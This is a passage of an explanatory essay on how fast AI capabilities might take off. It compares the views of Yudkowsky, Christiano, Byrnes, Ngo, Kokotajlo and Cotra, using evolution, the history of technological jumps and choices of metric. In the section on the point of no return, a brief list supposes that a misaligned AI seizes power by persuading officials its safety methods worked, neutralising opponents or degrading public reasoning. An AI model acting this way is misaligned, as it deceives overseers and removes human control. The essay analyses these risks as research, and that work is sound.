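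The next day, Yudkowsky added an argument based on the investor Peter Thiel's idea of secrets, which are important things that people could discover but few yet know. Innovators need to believe that such secrets exist. Yudkowsky said Christiano's view requires that there be none on the path to human-level AI. Otherwise, somebody could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, even if the rest of the industry was spending trillions on other approaches. He thought major advances often came from unusual projects at the edge of a large field. AlphaGo's developers, for instance, had few serious rivals, although many companies were investing billions in better software.

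This is a better reason to expect a surprise than the comparison with a reactor, because it explains how people could invest heavily and still miss what matters. But Yudkowsky conceded that the path might run through a well-funded area where many companies were competing. Christiano conceded that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

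Christiano and Yudkowsky went on looking for bets in the comments. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything and said that he saw more evidence against Yudkowsky's view than for it. They eventually found that they disagreed about when AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another commenter took a position between theirs, and expected at least 100 examples by 2030 of larger models suddenly gaining abilities. The commenter thought takeoff would begin with an unusually large jump, which would set off others. On that view, the last jump could be abrupt even though people had become used to smaller ones.

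### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, they answer the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* with "Probably." They accept that METR's time horizons have grown along a fairly smooth curve, but repeat the comparison with neutrons to argue that a smooth increase in one quantity can have dramatic results.

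Yudkowsky and Soares are less specific than Yudkowsky was in 2021 about what the threshold might be. Reaching it might take a model three or four times larger than today's, or an entirely new design and a decade of research. Progress might jump when AI gets better long-term memory, or when it can build smarter AI. They argue that because nobody knows what made humans so capable, nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar change.

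This kind of ignorance is a reason for caution, but it does not make a jump more likely. They mention that models grew roughly a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size. If size alone produced a threshold like the one they suspect in human evolution, it could have appeared at several points during that growth. It may still lie ahead, or depend on something other than size, but the range of possible thresholds is so wide that several more years of smooth progress would hardly be evidence against it.

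Yudkowsky and Soares no longer treat the speed of takeoff as very important to the outcome. They think it fairly likely that AI will improve itself extremely quickly, but their case for human extinction depends only on AI continuing to improve until it surpasses people. Fast takeoff matters to them mainly because it would leave less time to react. In another part of the supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, they doubt that a disaster caused by a weaker AI would lead the world to respond well. If it did, they think it would probably be because people were already worried.

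### Byrnes and a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, also expects an abrupt takeoff, but by a different mechanism than Yudkowsky does. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will never become superintelligent. He expects the jump to come from a different kind of AI that learns the way the human brain does, probably in 5 to 25 years.

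Byrnes believes intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet found. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as roughly the same learning system repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and the same design has let people learn farming, physics and how to run companies. He thinks an AI with a similar design could learn any job without anyone having to adapt it to each one.

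The new brain-like AI would attract little attention at first because language models would already do most things better. They learn quickly by imitating human writing, while the new AI would have to work out nearly everything from experience. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do valuable work that language models couldn't, its developers would have solved almost all the hard problems. He compares it to AlphaZero, which was difficult to bring up to the level of a skilled human player but then needed little extra work to become far better.

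He guesses that turning an AI that looks irrelevant into a superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He estimates that this stage would last two years at most, which is long enough for a team of 15 to do 30 person-years of work. At the lower end, a single training run could be enough. He expects the AI to need about as much computing power as one consumer graphics card provides, even for training, so its developers would not have to sell early versions to pay for data centres.

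Christiano would usually answer that people will exploit any easy improvement before AI reaches human level. Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every improvement. He argues that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle kept AI from becoming superintelligent for years while still letting it do impressive things, and he can't think of one. He also rejects the hope that weaker AI would use up the opportunities for gaining power before a superintelligence arrived. Even if mediocre human-level AI had five years to spread around the world, a much better AI could still outbid or defeat it.

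Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* objected to several of these steps. One argued that an incomplete version of the new AI would come before the complete one, which is Christiano's argument applied to Byrnes's own scenario. Another pointed out that several newer designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. This suggests that most gains come from scale rather than a hidden insight, although all these designs could share the same weakness. A third saw no reason to expect a breakthrough soon, because neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's methods. Someone replied that an amount of computing roughly equal to a human lifetime of thought now costs about $200,000, so many more people can afford the necessary experiments. That commenter did not think cheap computing alone justified more than about a 25% chance of a breakthrough within ten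 years.

Byrnes argues that the brain proves a better way of learning exists, and this part of his case is strong. But the abruptness of his scenario depends on his estimates of the work and computing required, which are guesses. If the method took 3,000 person-years to refine and thousands of chips to run, investors and governments would have much more to notice.

Byrnes has since softened his view of language models a little. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, recorded in early 2026, he had stopped saying that they would "plateau", and admitted that they were more powerful than he would have predicted if forced to guess. He still thought they could not spend years building new ideas on other new ideas, because their lasting knowledge comes from training. He also warned against generalising from their success at programming, because AI companies had put so much money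 and effort into training them for it.

In the same interview, Byrnes said he expected catastrophe or utopia to come before mass unemployment. But he would not set an upper limit on the unemployment AI could cause before then, because some jobs might not require much new thinking. He could be right about a sudden jump even if he is wrong that the world will look fairly ordinary beforehand, for example if language models transform the economy before a brain-like AI appears.

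The three versions of the abrupt view differ most on what causes the jump.

| | Yudkowsky in 2021 | Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 | Byrnes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the jump | A core of general ability or a critical point in self-improvement, perhaps in an obscure prototype | Unknown; a larger model, a missing ability or a new design | A brain-like AI that replaces language models |
| Role of self-improvement | One of the main causes | Fairly likely, but their case for extinction does not need it | Would shorten a takeoff that is already fast |
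| Length of the final stretch | A month, or possibly an hour, between mediocre and great self-improvement | No estimate | Zero to two years from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence |

*AI 2027* also forecasts a final stretch of months, but one in which AIs do millions of person-years of research. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like AI good enough to do such research would already have the general ability that matters, and that the decisive change would have happened before that research started.

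## Human evolution and past inventions as evidence about sudden jumps

Yudkowsky, like Byrnes, draws on the human brain, but his evidence is how quickly it came to matter. Christiano relies more on the history of technology, where he thinks progress has mostly been smooth. Each has an answer to the other's evidence.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humanity's "brain tech" but less than 10% of its effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten makes the argument by comparing brain sizes. Chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second led to language,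 mathematics and nuclear weapons. If AI is similar, developers could enlarge their models several times with ordinary results before the next increase produces an extraordinary one.

The same article makes a deliberately forced comparison of dates. Seven million years is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the time since AI research began in the mid-1950s is about a year. On that scale, AI would go from chimpanzee level to human level too quickly for the world economy to complete a four-year doubling in between.

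Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or culture. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better inventors without helping them have more offspring. Natural selection doesn't favor skills because they will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation even if the group gains a lot. Once such skills began to improve an individual's chances of reproducing, they could improve quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales rise sharply, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

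AI developers are trying to make AI useful all along, so Christiano's reading predicts that its usefulness will grow fairly steadily.

Yudkowsky accepted that a deliberate search for general ability would probably follow a somewhat different curve than evolution did, but he argued that the human case still shows what is possible. Evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to produce a far more general one. Early humans evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, and much the same brain later designed nuclear power plants. He inferred that AI developers may come across a similar change, possibly before narrower AI transforms the economy. He conceded that current training methods, which learn vast numbers of shallow patterns from data, might follow a path slightly closer to the one Christiano expects.

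Both views of evolution could be right. A small change may produce broad ability, and developers looking for it may still find a weak version early. The human case is good evidence that such changes exist, but much weaker evidence of when AI developers will find one.

### Ngo's assessment

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. He concentrated on culture because intellectual work depends heavily on learning from others and adding to what they know. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI.

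Ngo considered three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture, and estimated how likely each was to be the most important:

- Evolution did not select for it directly (45%). Language is useless without a listener, and listeners need some reason to trust speakers. This explanation fits Christiano's argument best, although Ngo pointed out that other kinds of cooperation have overcome similar problems, often by starting among relatives.
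- Culture is not very useful until a species has other abilities (40%). If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about 10 learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 20, and at 99% through 100. A modest gain in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable.
- Culture is too complex to evolve without those other abilities (15%). Once they are in place, it might develop quickly.

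The last two explanations suggest that AI could improve abruptly even if developers had always aimed for the right thing, because some skills become useful or achievable only after AI has acquired others.

Ngo also doubted that developers would always aim for the right thing. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*, and Ngo thought such an oversight could happen again. Or developers may know what they want but be unable to train for it directly. They might train an AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that skills carry over to other work, as happened with GPT-3. They would then be much like evolution, selecting for one ability and getting another as a side effect. This is the most serious problem for Christiano's reply, because a company's desire for a useful product does not determine what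 its training process rewards.

In the comments on Ngo's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended Christiano with an analogy. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra may learn it very quickly after years of practising related mathematics. This looks like a jump only because the physicist was not trying to learn algebra before. Shah expected no such jump in AI because developers are already selecting for intelligence. Ngo asked what would happen if someone bred monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought they would reach one much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

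Another commenter argued that Christiano needs a "yes" to both of Ngo's questions. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, which seems to leave 85% for Yudkowsky's view. Yet Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. He explained that with each added layer of argument, he became less sure that it was about the right thing. His caution was reasonable, since some readers thought a "yes" to the first question supported Yudkowsky instead.

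A later essay, *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans overcame this obstacle through culture. AI developers do not face it in the same form, because they can copy a trained model and they train it on humanity's accumulated writing from the start. This makes human evolution considerably weaker evidence for a sudden jump in AI. But today's language models keep little of what they learn while working, so an AI that could build up knowledge and share it among millions of copies might still produce a smaller jump of the same kind.

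### How often technology has jumped

The most systematic evidence on technology comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers collected about 90 suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump by asking on social media, offering a reward and searching for graphs with abrupt changes. They then examined 38 trends in 21 areas for which they could find data.

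AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a trend that had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so it counts as a 95-year jump. The researchers recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They called a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

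They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
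| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a human-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
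| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

Some of these jumps mattered less than their size suggests. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2020) reports that the *Great Eastern* lost money for years and apparently never filled its cargo holds. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for about a month. The Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a city.

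Single features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. AI Impacts counted no large jumps in the six trends that measured how well a product does its main job. This fits Christiano's view that qualities people work hard on improve steadily. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace left open whether the amount of effort explains the difference.

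### What the base rate means for AI

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as an upper bound for similar trends, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere separately found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the figure falls to 8%.

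On average, each trend in AI Impacts' collection had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, but such jumps made up about 14% of all progress. If human-level AI were an arbitrary point on one of these trends, the chance of reaching it in a large jump would be roughly one in seven.

These figures are weak evidence about takeoff, because they measure jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, and AI already progresses very fast. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Epoch AI measured, ten years would multiply it about 20 billion times. Davidson's best guess for the effective-compute gap between AI that can do 20% of intellectual tasks and AI that can do all of them was only 10,000-fold. If developers crossed that gap overnight, AI Impacts' method would record a jump of less than four years, too small to count. Takeoff could therefore be abrupt even if large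 jumps are as rare as Christiano thinks.

The same problem applies to the two AI trends in the collection. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a leading competition in 2012. The chess trend was so smooth that a program four years ahead of it in 2008 stands out, and a four-year jump would be very large in AI today.

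Grace also found that progress changed pace sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She checked this only quickly, but if it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Five disputed inventions

Yudkowsky supported his view with examples of inventions that seemed to appear suddenly. He gave no data for them, and each looks sudden by one measure and gradual by another.

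The Wright Flyer of 1903 looks sudden if the question is whether a powered aeroplane can fly. As Yudkowsky pointed out, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. But speed improved smoothly. The Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. In airspeed records between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, made by a jet in 1956. Aeroplanes did cause a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but not until 1919, when one first had the range to do it without stopping. By then they had been improving for 16 years, so anyone following their range and speed could have seen the jump coming.

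Fermi's first nuclear pile looks like a sudden jump if the measure is whether the reaction can sustain itself, but like smooth progress if the measure is the multiplication factor. Yudkowsky agreed that an almost critical pile had existed an hour earlier. The nuclear bomb is a stronger example of the sudden jumps he argues for. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength by weight, and early nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power for the cost, though the evidence is weak. The jump in strength by weight still mattered, because a country at war may care more about how much one aircraft can destroy than about the price.

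Yudkowsky argued that no cryptocurrency a year earlier had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions. Bitcoin therefore looks sudden when measured by the number of cryptocurrency transactions, but its share of the world's payments or wealth grew from almost nothing over many years. Bitcoin started in 2009, and all bitcoins together were not worth $1 trillion until 2021. Although the invention was abrupt, people had plenty of time to notice it before it became important.

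DeepMind's AlphaGo looks like a sudden jump in the strength of the best Go programs, but its technology looks like a smooth continuation of earlier work, since Yudkowsky himself said that it added very little to existing methods. It is unclear how much of the jump came from more powerful hardware. According to *Discontinuous Progress*, AI Impacts listed the strength of Go programs, adjusted for hardware, as a particularly important case to check. However, Go is not among the 38 trends AI Impacts later published.

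AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's second program for predicting the shapes of proteins, looks like a sudden jump in accuracy. Yudkowsky said that it shocked researchers in the field even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them, and that only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. Progress looks smooth when measured by the program's effect on people's lives, which he considered small in 2021 because medicines still had to go through slow approval. A slightly worse version came first, as Christiano would expect, but it was much less useful.

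The atomic bomb and AlphaFold 2 are Yudkowsky's best examples, because both were jumps in something people were trying hard to improve or badly wanted. The Wright Flyer and Bitcoin are weaker examples. Both were new kinds of thing, but they worked poorly at first and took more than a decade to have large effects.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

Astral Codex Ten describes much of this debate as "reference class tennis", in which people trade analogies. Christiano compares AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, chess programs, computers and ships, while Yudkowsky compares it to nuclear bombs, the Wright Flyer and human evolution. In 2013, Yudkowsky himself concluded that the available analogies were too contradictory to settle the matter.

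A single example can support either side. Christiano counts ships as a case of smooth progress, but AI Impacts includes the *Great Eastern* among its ten large jumps. The size of that jump depends on which curve the researchers extend. If they assume that ships had been growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. The growth of British warships fits an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

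Yudkowsky argues that people can nearly always find a precursor in hindsight. This is a fair objection to anyone who picks a measure of progress after seeing the result, and it applies equally to people who search for a measure that jumped. A forecast of smooth or sudden progress is much more useful if the forecaster names the measure in advance.

The causes of past jumps are more informative than their number. Grace lists four features of nuclear weapons that may explain the jump they produced. They used a newly discovered physical phenomenon. The Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, was probably a sharp increase in spending on explosives research. By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, the weapons were already well worth building. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

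AI shares some of these features but not others. Companies already invest heavily in it, and people have recognised the value of human-level AI for decades, so a sudden rush of money into a neglected field is unlikely. The two camps disagree about whether there is an undiscovered method, as Byrnes believes, or a critical threshold, as Yudkowsky suspects. The history of nuclear weapons shows why these questions matter, but answering them requires evidence about AI.

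### Smooth computing power and sudden abilities

Computing power can grow smoothly while particular abilities jump. For example, the speed and range of aeroplanes both improved steadily, but aeroplanes could not break the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they had enough range to make the crossing. AI may likewise improve at many things before it can do a task that requires all of them.

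If a calculation has 20 steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong, an AI that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve it about 1% of the time. If the AI halves its error rate three times, it will get each step right 97.5% of the time and solve the problem 60% of the time. Someone who looks only at final answers will see a sudden jump in ability, even though the AI's accuracy on each step improved gradually.

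Yudkowsky noted that many abilities seemed to "click" at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But GPT-3 had about 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2. A step that large can make gradual improvement look sudden, so the comparison does not by itself show a threshold.

Ngo asked whether growth in computing power makes the effects of new ideas smoother or more abrupt. If computing power can substitute for ideas, its steady growth will keep progress going between discoveries. If the two complement each other, a discovery will have a larger effect when more computing power is available. Ngo was very uncertain, but guessed that computing power in AI had shifted from substituting for ideas to complementing them as researchers stopped building specialist knowledge into their programs.

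Suppose computing power grows fourfold a year, and a new training method improves today's systems as much as a fourfold increase in computing power would. Developers who find it now gain one year of progress. But if the method works better in larger systems, it might be worth a 64-fold increase in a few years, and developers who had overlooked it until then would gain three years of progress at once. The experiments in which researchers retrained old AI designs support Ngo's guess, because most of the efficiency gains they measured came from methods whose benefits depend on scale. The experiments do not show that anyone is overlooking a method that would cause a large jump.

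Ngo also argued that the usefulness of AI may grow more smoothly than its abilities because people can fill in for the skills it lacks. A wild animal, by contrast, must do everything it needs to survive on its own. In the 20-step calculation, for example, an AI that rarely finishes alone can still save a lot of work if a person can find and correct the one wrong step. This protection against sudden change weakens as companies let AI carry out whole projects without people, because the last missing skill can then determine whether a project succeeds.

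## Ways to measure how far AI has changed the world

Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the world before human-level AI arrives, while Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on trend until very late. Both could be right if AI transforms politics, war and research while output grows by its usual 3% a year. The dispute about the years before human-level AI is therefore partly about what to measure. The main candidates are world output, the abilities of AI systems, the speed of AI research and the speed of progress in physical technology, and these could start to change years apart.

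### World output

One measure is economic output, which covers the whole economy and is already tracked by statisticians in nearly every country. It is also hard for hype to distort, because an impressive AI demonstration does not itself increase output.

Its weakness is that it lags behind technological change. In a comment on Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Matthew Barnett pointed out that technological revolutions usually come before the productivity growth they cause. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring. A new technology may even lower output at first.

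Economic output may also respond weakly to automation. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but very slowly, because the tasks people still do limit output even after machines have taken over most tasks.

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains that new goods can lower measured GDP growth even when they make people better off. The growth rate is an average of how fast the quantity of each good is growing, weighted by how much people spend on it. Suppose an economy produces only food, and 5% more of it each year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. If the number of performances grows by 1% a year and people come to spend half their money on them, measured growth falls to 3%, even though people have as much food as they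 would have had anyway, and music as well. AI could invent new goods so quickly that they keep lowering measured growth in this way.

Trammell thinks there is about a 50% chance that growth will never exceed ten times its current rate, even though he thinks machines will probably end up doing everything. If growth never exceeds that limit, about 30% a year, output will take at least 2.6 years or so to double, so the one-year doubling in Christiano's definition will never happen. Still, Trammell tentatively accepts that output may be a fair guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people divide their attention roughly as they divide their spending.

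Output changes late, so measuring it tends to make the years before human-level AI look ordinary, as the abrupt view predicts. A boom in output before human-level AI would therefore be strong evidence for the gradual view, but the lack of a boom would be much weaker evidence against it.

### Why the point of no return may come before a boom

Kokotajlo objects that economic output may change too late to matter. He is interested in the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come when developers deploy a dangerous AI, when they finish training it, or years earlier.

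*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* starts from the fact that a boom and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities. Each would follow some set of abilities after some delay. Nobody has shown that the two sets of abilities are closely related or that the delays are similar, so the two events could be years apart in either direction. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first, for several reasons:

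- New abilities tend to appear in expensive systems. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but it could be the power behind a political faction.
- To speed up the world economy, companies have to design products, test them and build factories. Seizing power can be quicker. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
- An AI with bad goals might only have to neutralise its opponents. It could persuade officials that its developers' safety methods had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which many respected people would already be saying.
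- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research to themselves, so that the economy never benefits from it.
- AI built for persuasion could damage public reasoning so badly that people can no longer deal with the risks.

Kokotajlo added that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth. A commenter, Vaniver, objected that governments with nuclear weapons are also trying to make the world richer. Kokotajlo clarified that by accelerating growth he meant raising it to a noticeably higher rate, such as 9% a year.

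His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for other societies to change that. World output did not take off until around 1850. He later wrote that he took seriously an objection Christiano had to this precedent. One weakness is that growth in parts of Europe had sped up before 1700, so people watching the right country might have had some warning. By one set of estimates, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries.

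Christiano was not convinced by the essay as a whole and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so they would have months or years to use each AI before a substantially better one appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his mind.

Kokotajlo makes a good case that losing control of AI and an AI-driven economic boom need not coincide. His case that loss of control would come first is weaker. He lists many ways it could happen early, and the more ways there are, the more likely it is that one of them happens. But someone could write a similar list of ways for an economic boom to start early. He called his own arguments inconclusive.

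He proposed judging takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower the more of these are true:

- Smaller AI failures have given people something to learn from.
- The leading AIs differ from one another, rather than all being versions of one model.
- People are alarmed about AI.
- Many projects share in the progress.
- The world is already strange and changing fast.

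Another commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability, meaning that no AI gains a transformative ability while most influential people think this is very unlikely to happen within a year.

Takeoff can be slow by these conditions and fast by Christiano's test. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI is hugely profitable and alarms everyone, but takes years to spread widely enough to affect output. An AI takes control in the meantime, and growth later jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period at 30%. In another scenario, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which is slow by Christiano's test.

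Conditions such as whether the world is strange yet are closer to what Christiano and Yudkowsky care about than growth rates are. But they are harder to score, because people can easily disagree about them but can look up whether output has doubled.

### The abilities of AI systems

Developers can test what an AI can do as soon as they finish training it, so ability is the earliest of the four measures to change. The AI Futures Project measures takeoff by ability, from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. It counts an AI as superintelligent when, at virtually all intellectual tasks, the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. In December 2025, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that the transition from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years.

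AI can score very well on tests while having little practical effect. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on these tasks shortly after the benchmark's release, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Many real jobs lack the clear instructions and complete materials that come with a benchmark task.

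Measures of ability overstate how much AI has changed the world. They often show fairly smooth progress, as the gradual view predicts. But this does little to settle which view is right, because Yudkowsky and Soares accept that progress has been smooth and still expect a jump.

### The speed of AI research

A third measure is how fast AI is improving compared with some earlier period. This captures the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, and it can change even if the rest of the economy does not.

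Anthropic uses a measure of this kind in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions under which the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from extra chips or other inputs.

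Both conditions are hard to check. The answer depends on which tests and which earlier period are used, and nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, but that the figure varies from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Outsiders also depend on the company for data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

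Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and its wording, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. Anyone who waits for full automation may therefore miss the start of the acceleration.

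If research speeds up well before AI reaches human level, Christiano is right that AI becomes mediocre at improving AI before it becomes great at it. But if the speedup stays inside a few companies, most people will still experience the abrupt takeoff that Yudkowsky predicts.

### The speed of physical technology

Cotra's *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) proposes progress in physical technology as a measure, because weapons, factories and medicines depend on it. The baseline is the average pace of progress over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. Cotra then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace the fields would then make in each calendar year.

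She compares three possible curves:

- **Abrupt takeoff.** Once AI fully automates AI research, it becomes unfathomably superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly improves during those months. Then, in months, weeks or even days, AI creates technologies that would have taken people centuries.
- **Gradual takeoff.** AI still improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines have also automated the physical work of making chips, power plants and robots. Physical technology starts to speed up before AI can do all scientific thinking, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years.
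- **No takeoff.** AI makes research modestly faster, or merely keeps progress from slowing down.

Cotra thinks most people who are unconcerned about extinction from AI expect no takeoff, even if they expect "AGI" within a few years. She thinks differences in how much takeoff people expect underlie a huge range of disagreements about risk.

One of her examples is whether the first country to develop human-level AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage. If technology advances by 10 years each calendar year, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace, and if it advances by 400 years, the same lead equals 200 years. A misaligned AI is also more dangerous if it can easily design a plague and machines that let it survive without people. Slowing AI down is more attractive if it gives people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that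 of 2200.

Her claim explains much of the disagreement between safety researchers and their critics, but less of the disagreement among safety researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI would probably kill everyone whether takeoff is fast or slow. Several of the routes to a point of no return that Kokotajlo describes, such as persuasion or a political takeover, need no new physical technology.

Cotra's question also moves part of the dispute to a later period. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued mostly about the world before human-level AI. Cotra measures time from the point when AI can do all scientific thinking, and her curves differ most after that. Before that point, only the gradual curve rises noticeably. On the abrupt view, physical technology is the last of the four measures to change, because the AI becomes superhuman first.

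She gave all three curves the same starting date so they would be easier to compare. In a note to the essay on Planned Obsolescence, she adds that someone who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects AI to automate science later, which leaves more time for progress to speed up beforehand. She also notes that AI's intellectual abilities would grow rapidly but smoothly, even where the curve for physical technology rises sharply. People outside AI companies would notice the technology more than the abilities.

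### When to start and stop the clock

The length of a takeoff depends on which events mark its beginning and end. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that a change of definition can double or triple the forecasts of people who expect powerful AI within a few years. She defines three stages of automation by imagining that either the people or the machines disappear from a field:

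- *Adequacy* is when AI could make at least some progress without any people. Farming is far from this stage. Tractors have made farmers vastly more productive, but without people they would just sit there.
- *Parity* is when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the people.
- *Supremacy* is when progress would speed up without the people. Chess has reached this stage, because a human partner now adds only cost.

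She applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder amounts to the parity stage for programming.

In April 2026, Cotra thought AI research was very close to adequacy and would reach it within a couple of years. She expected parity about two years after that and supremacy within another year. Her median dates were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. By her estimates, the same takeoff would have very different lengths depending on which milestones are used to measure it.

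| Start | End | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Parity in AI research | Supremacy in AI research | Up to 1 year |
| Parity in AI research | Parity in AI production | 2.5 years |
| Adequacy in AI research | Supremacy in AI research | 3 years |
| Adequacy in AI research | Parity in AI production | 4.5 years |

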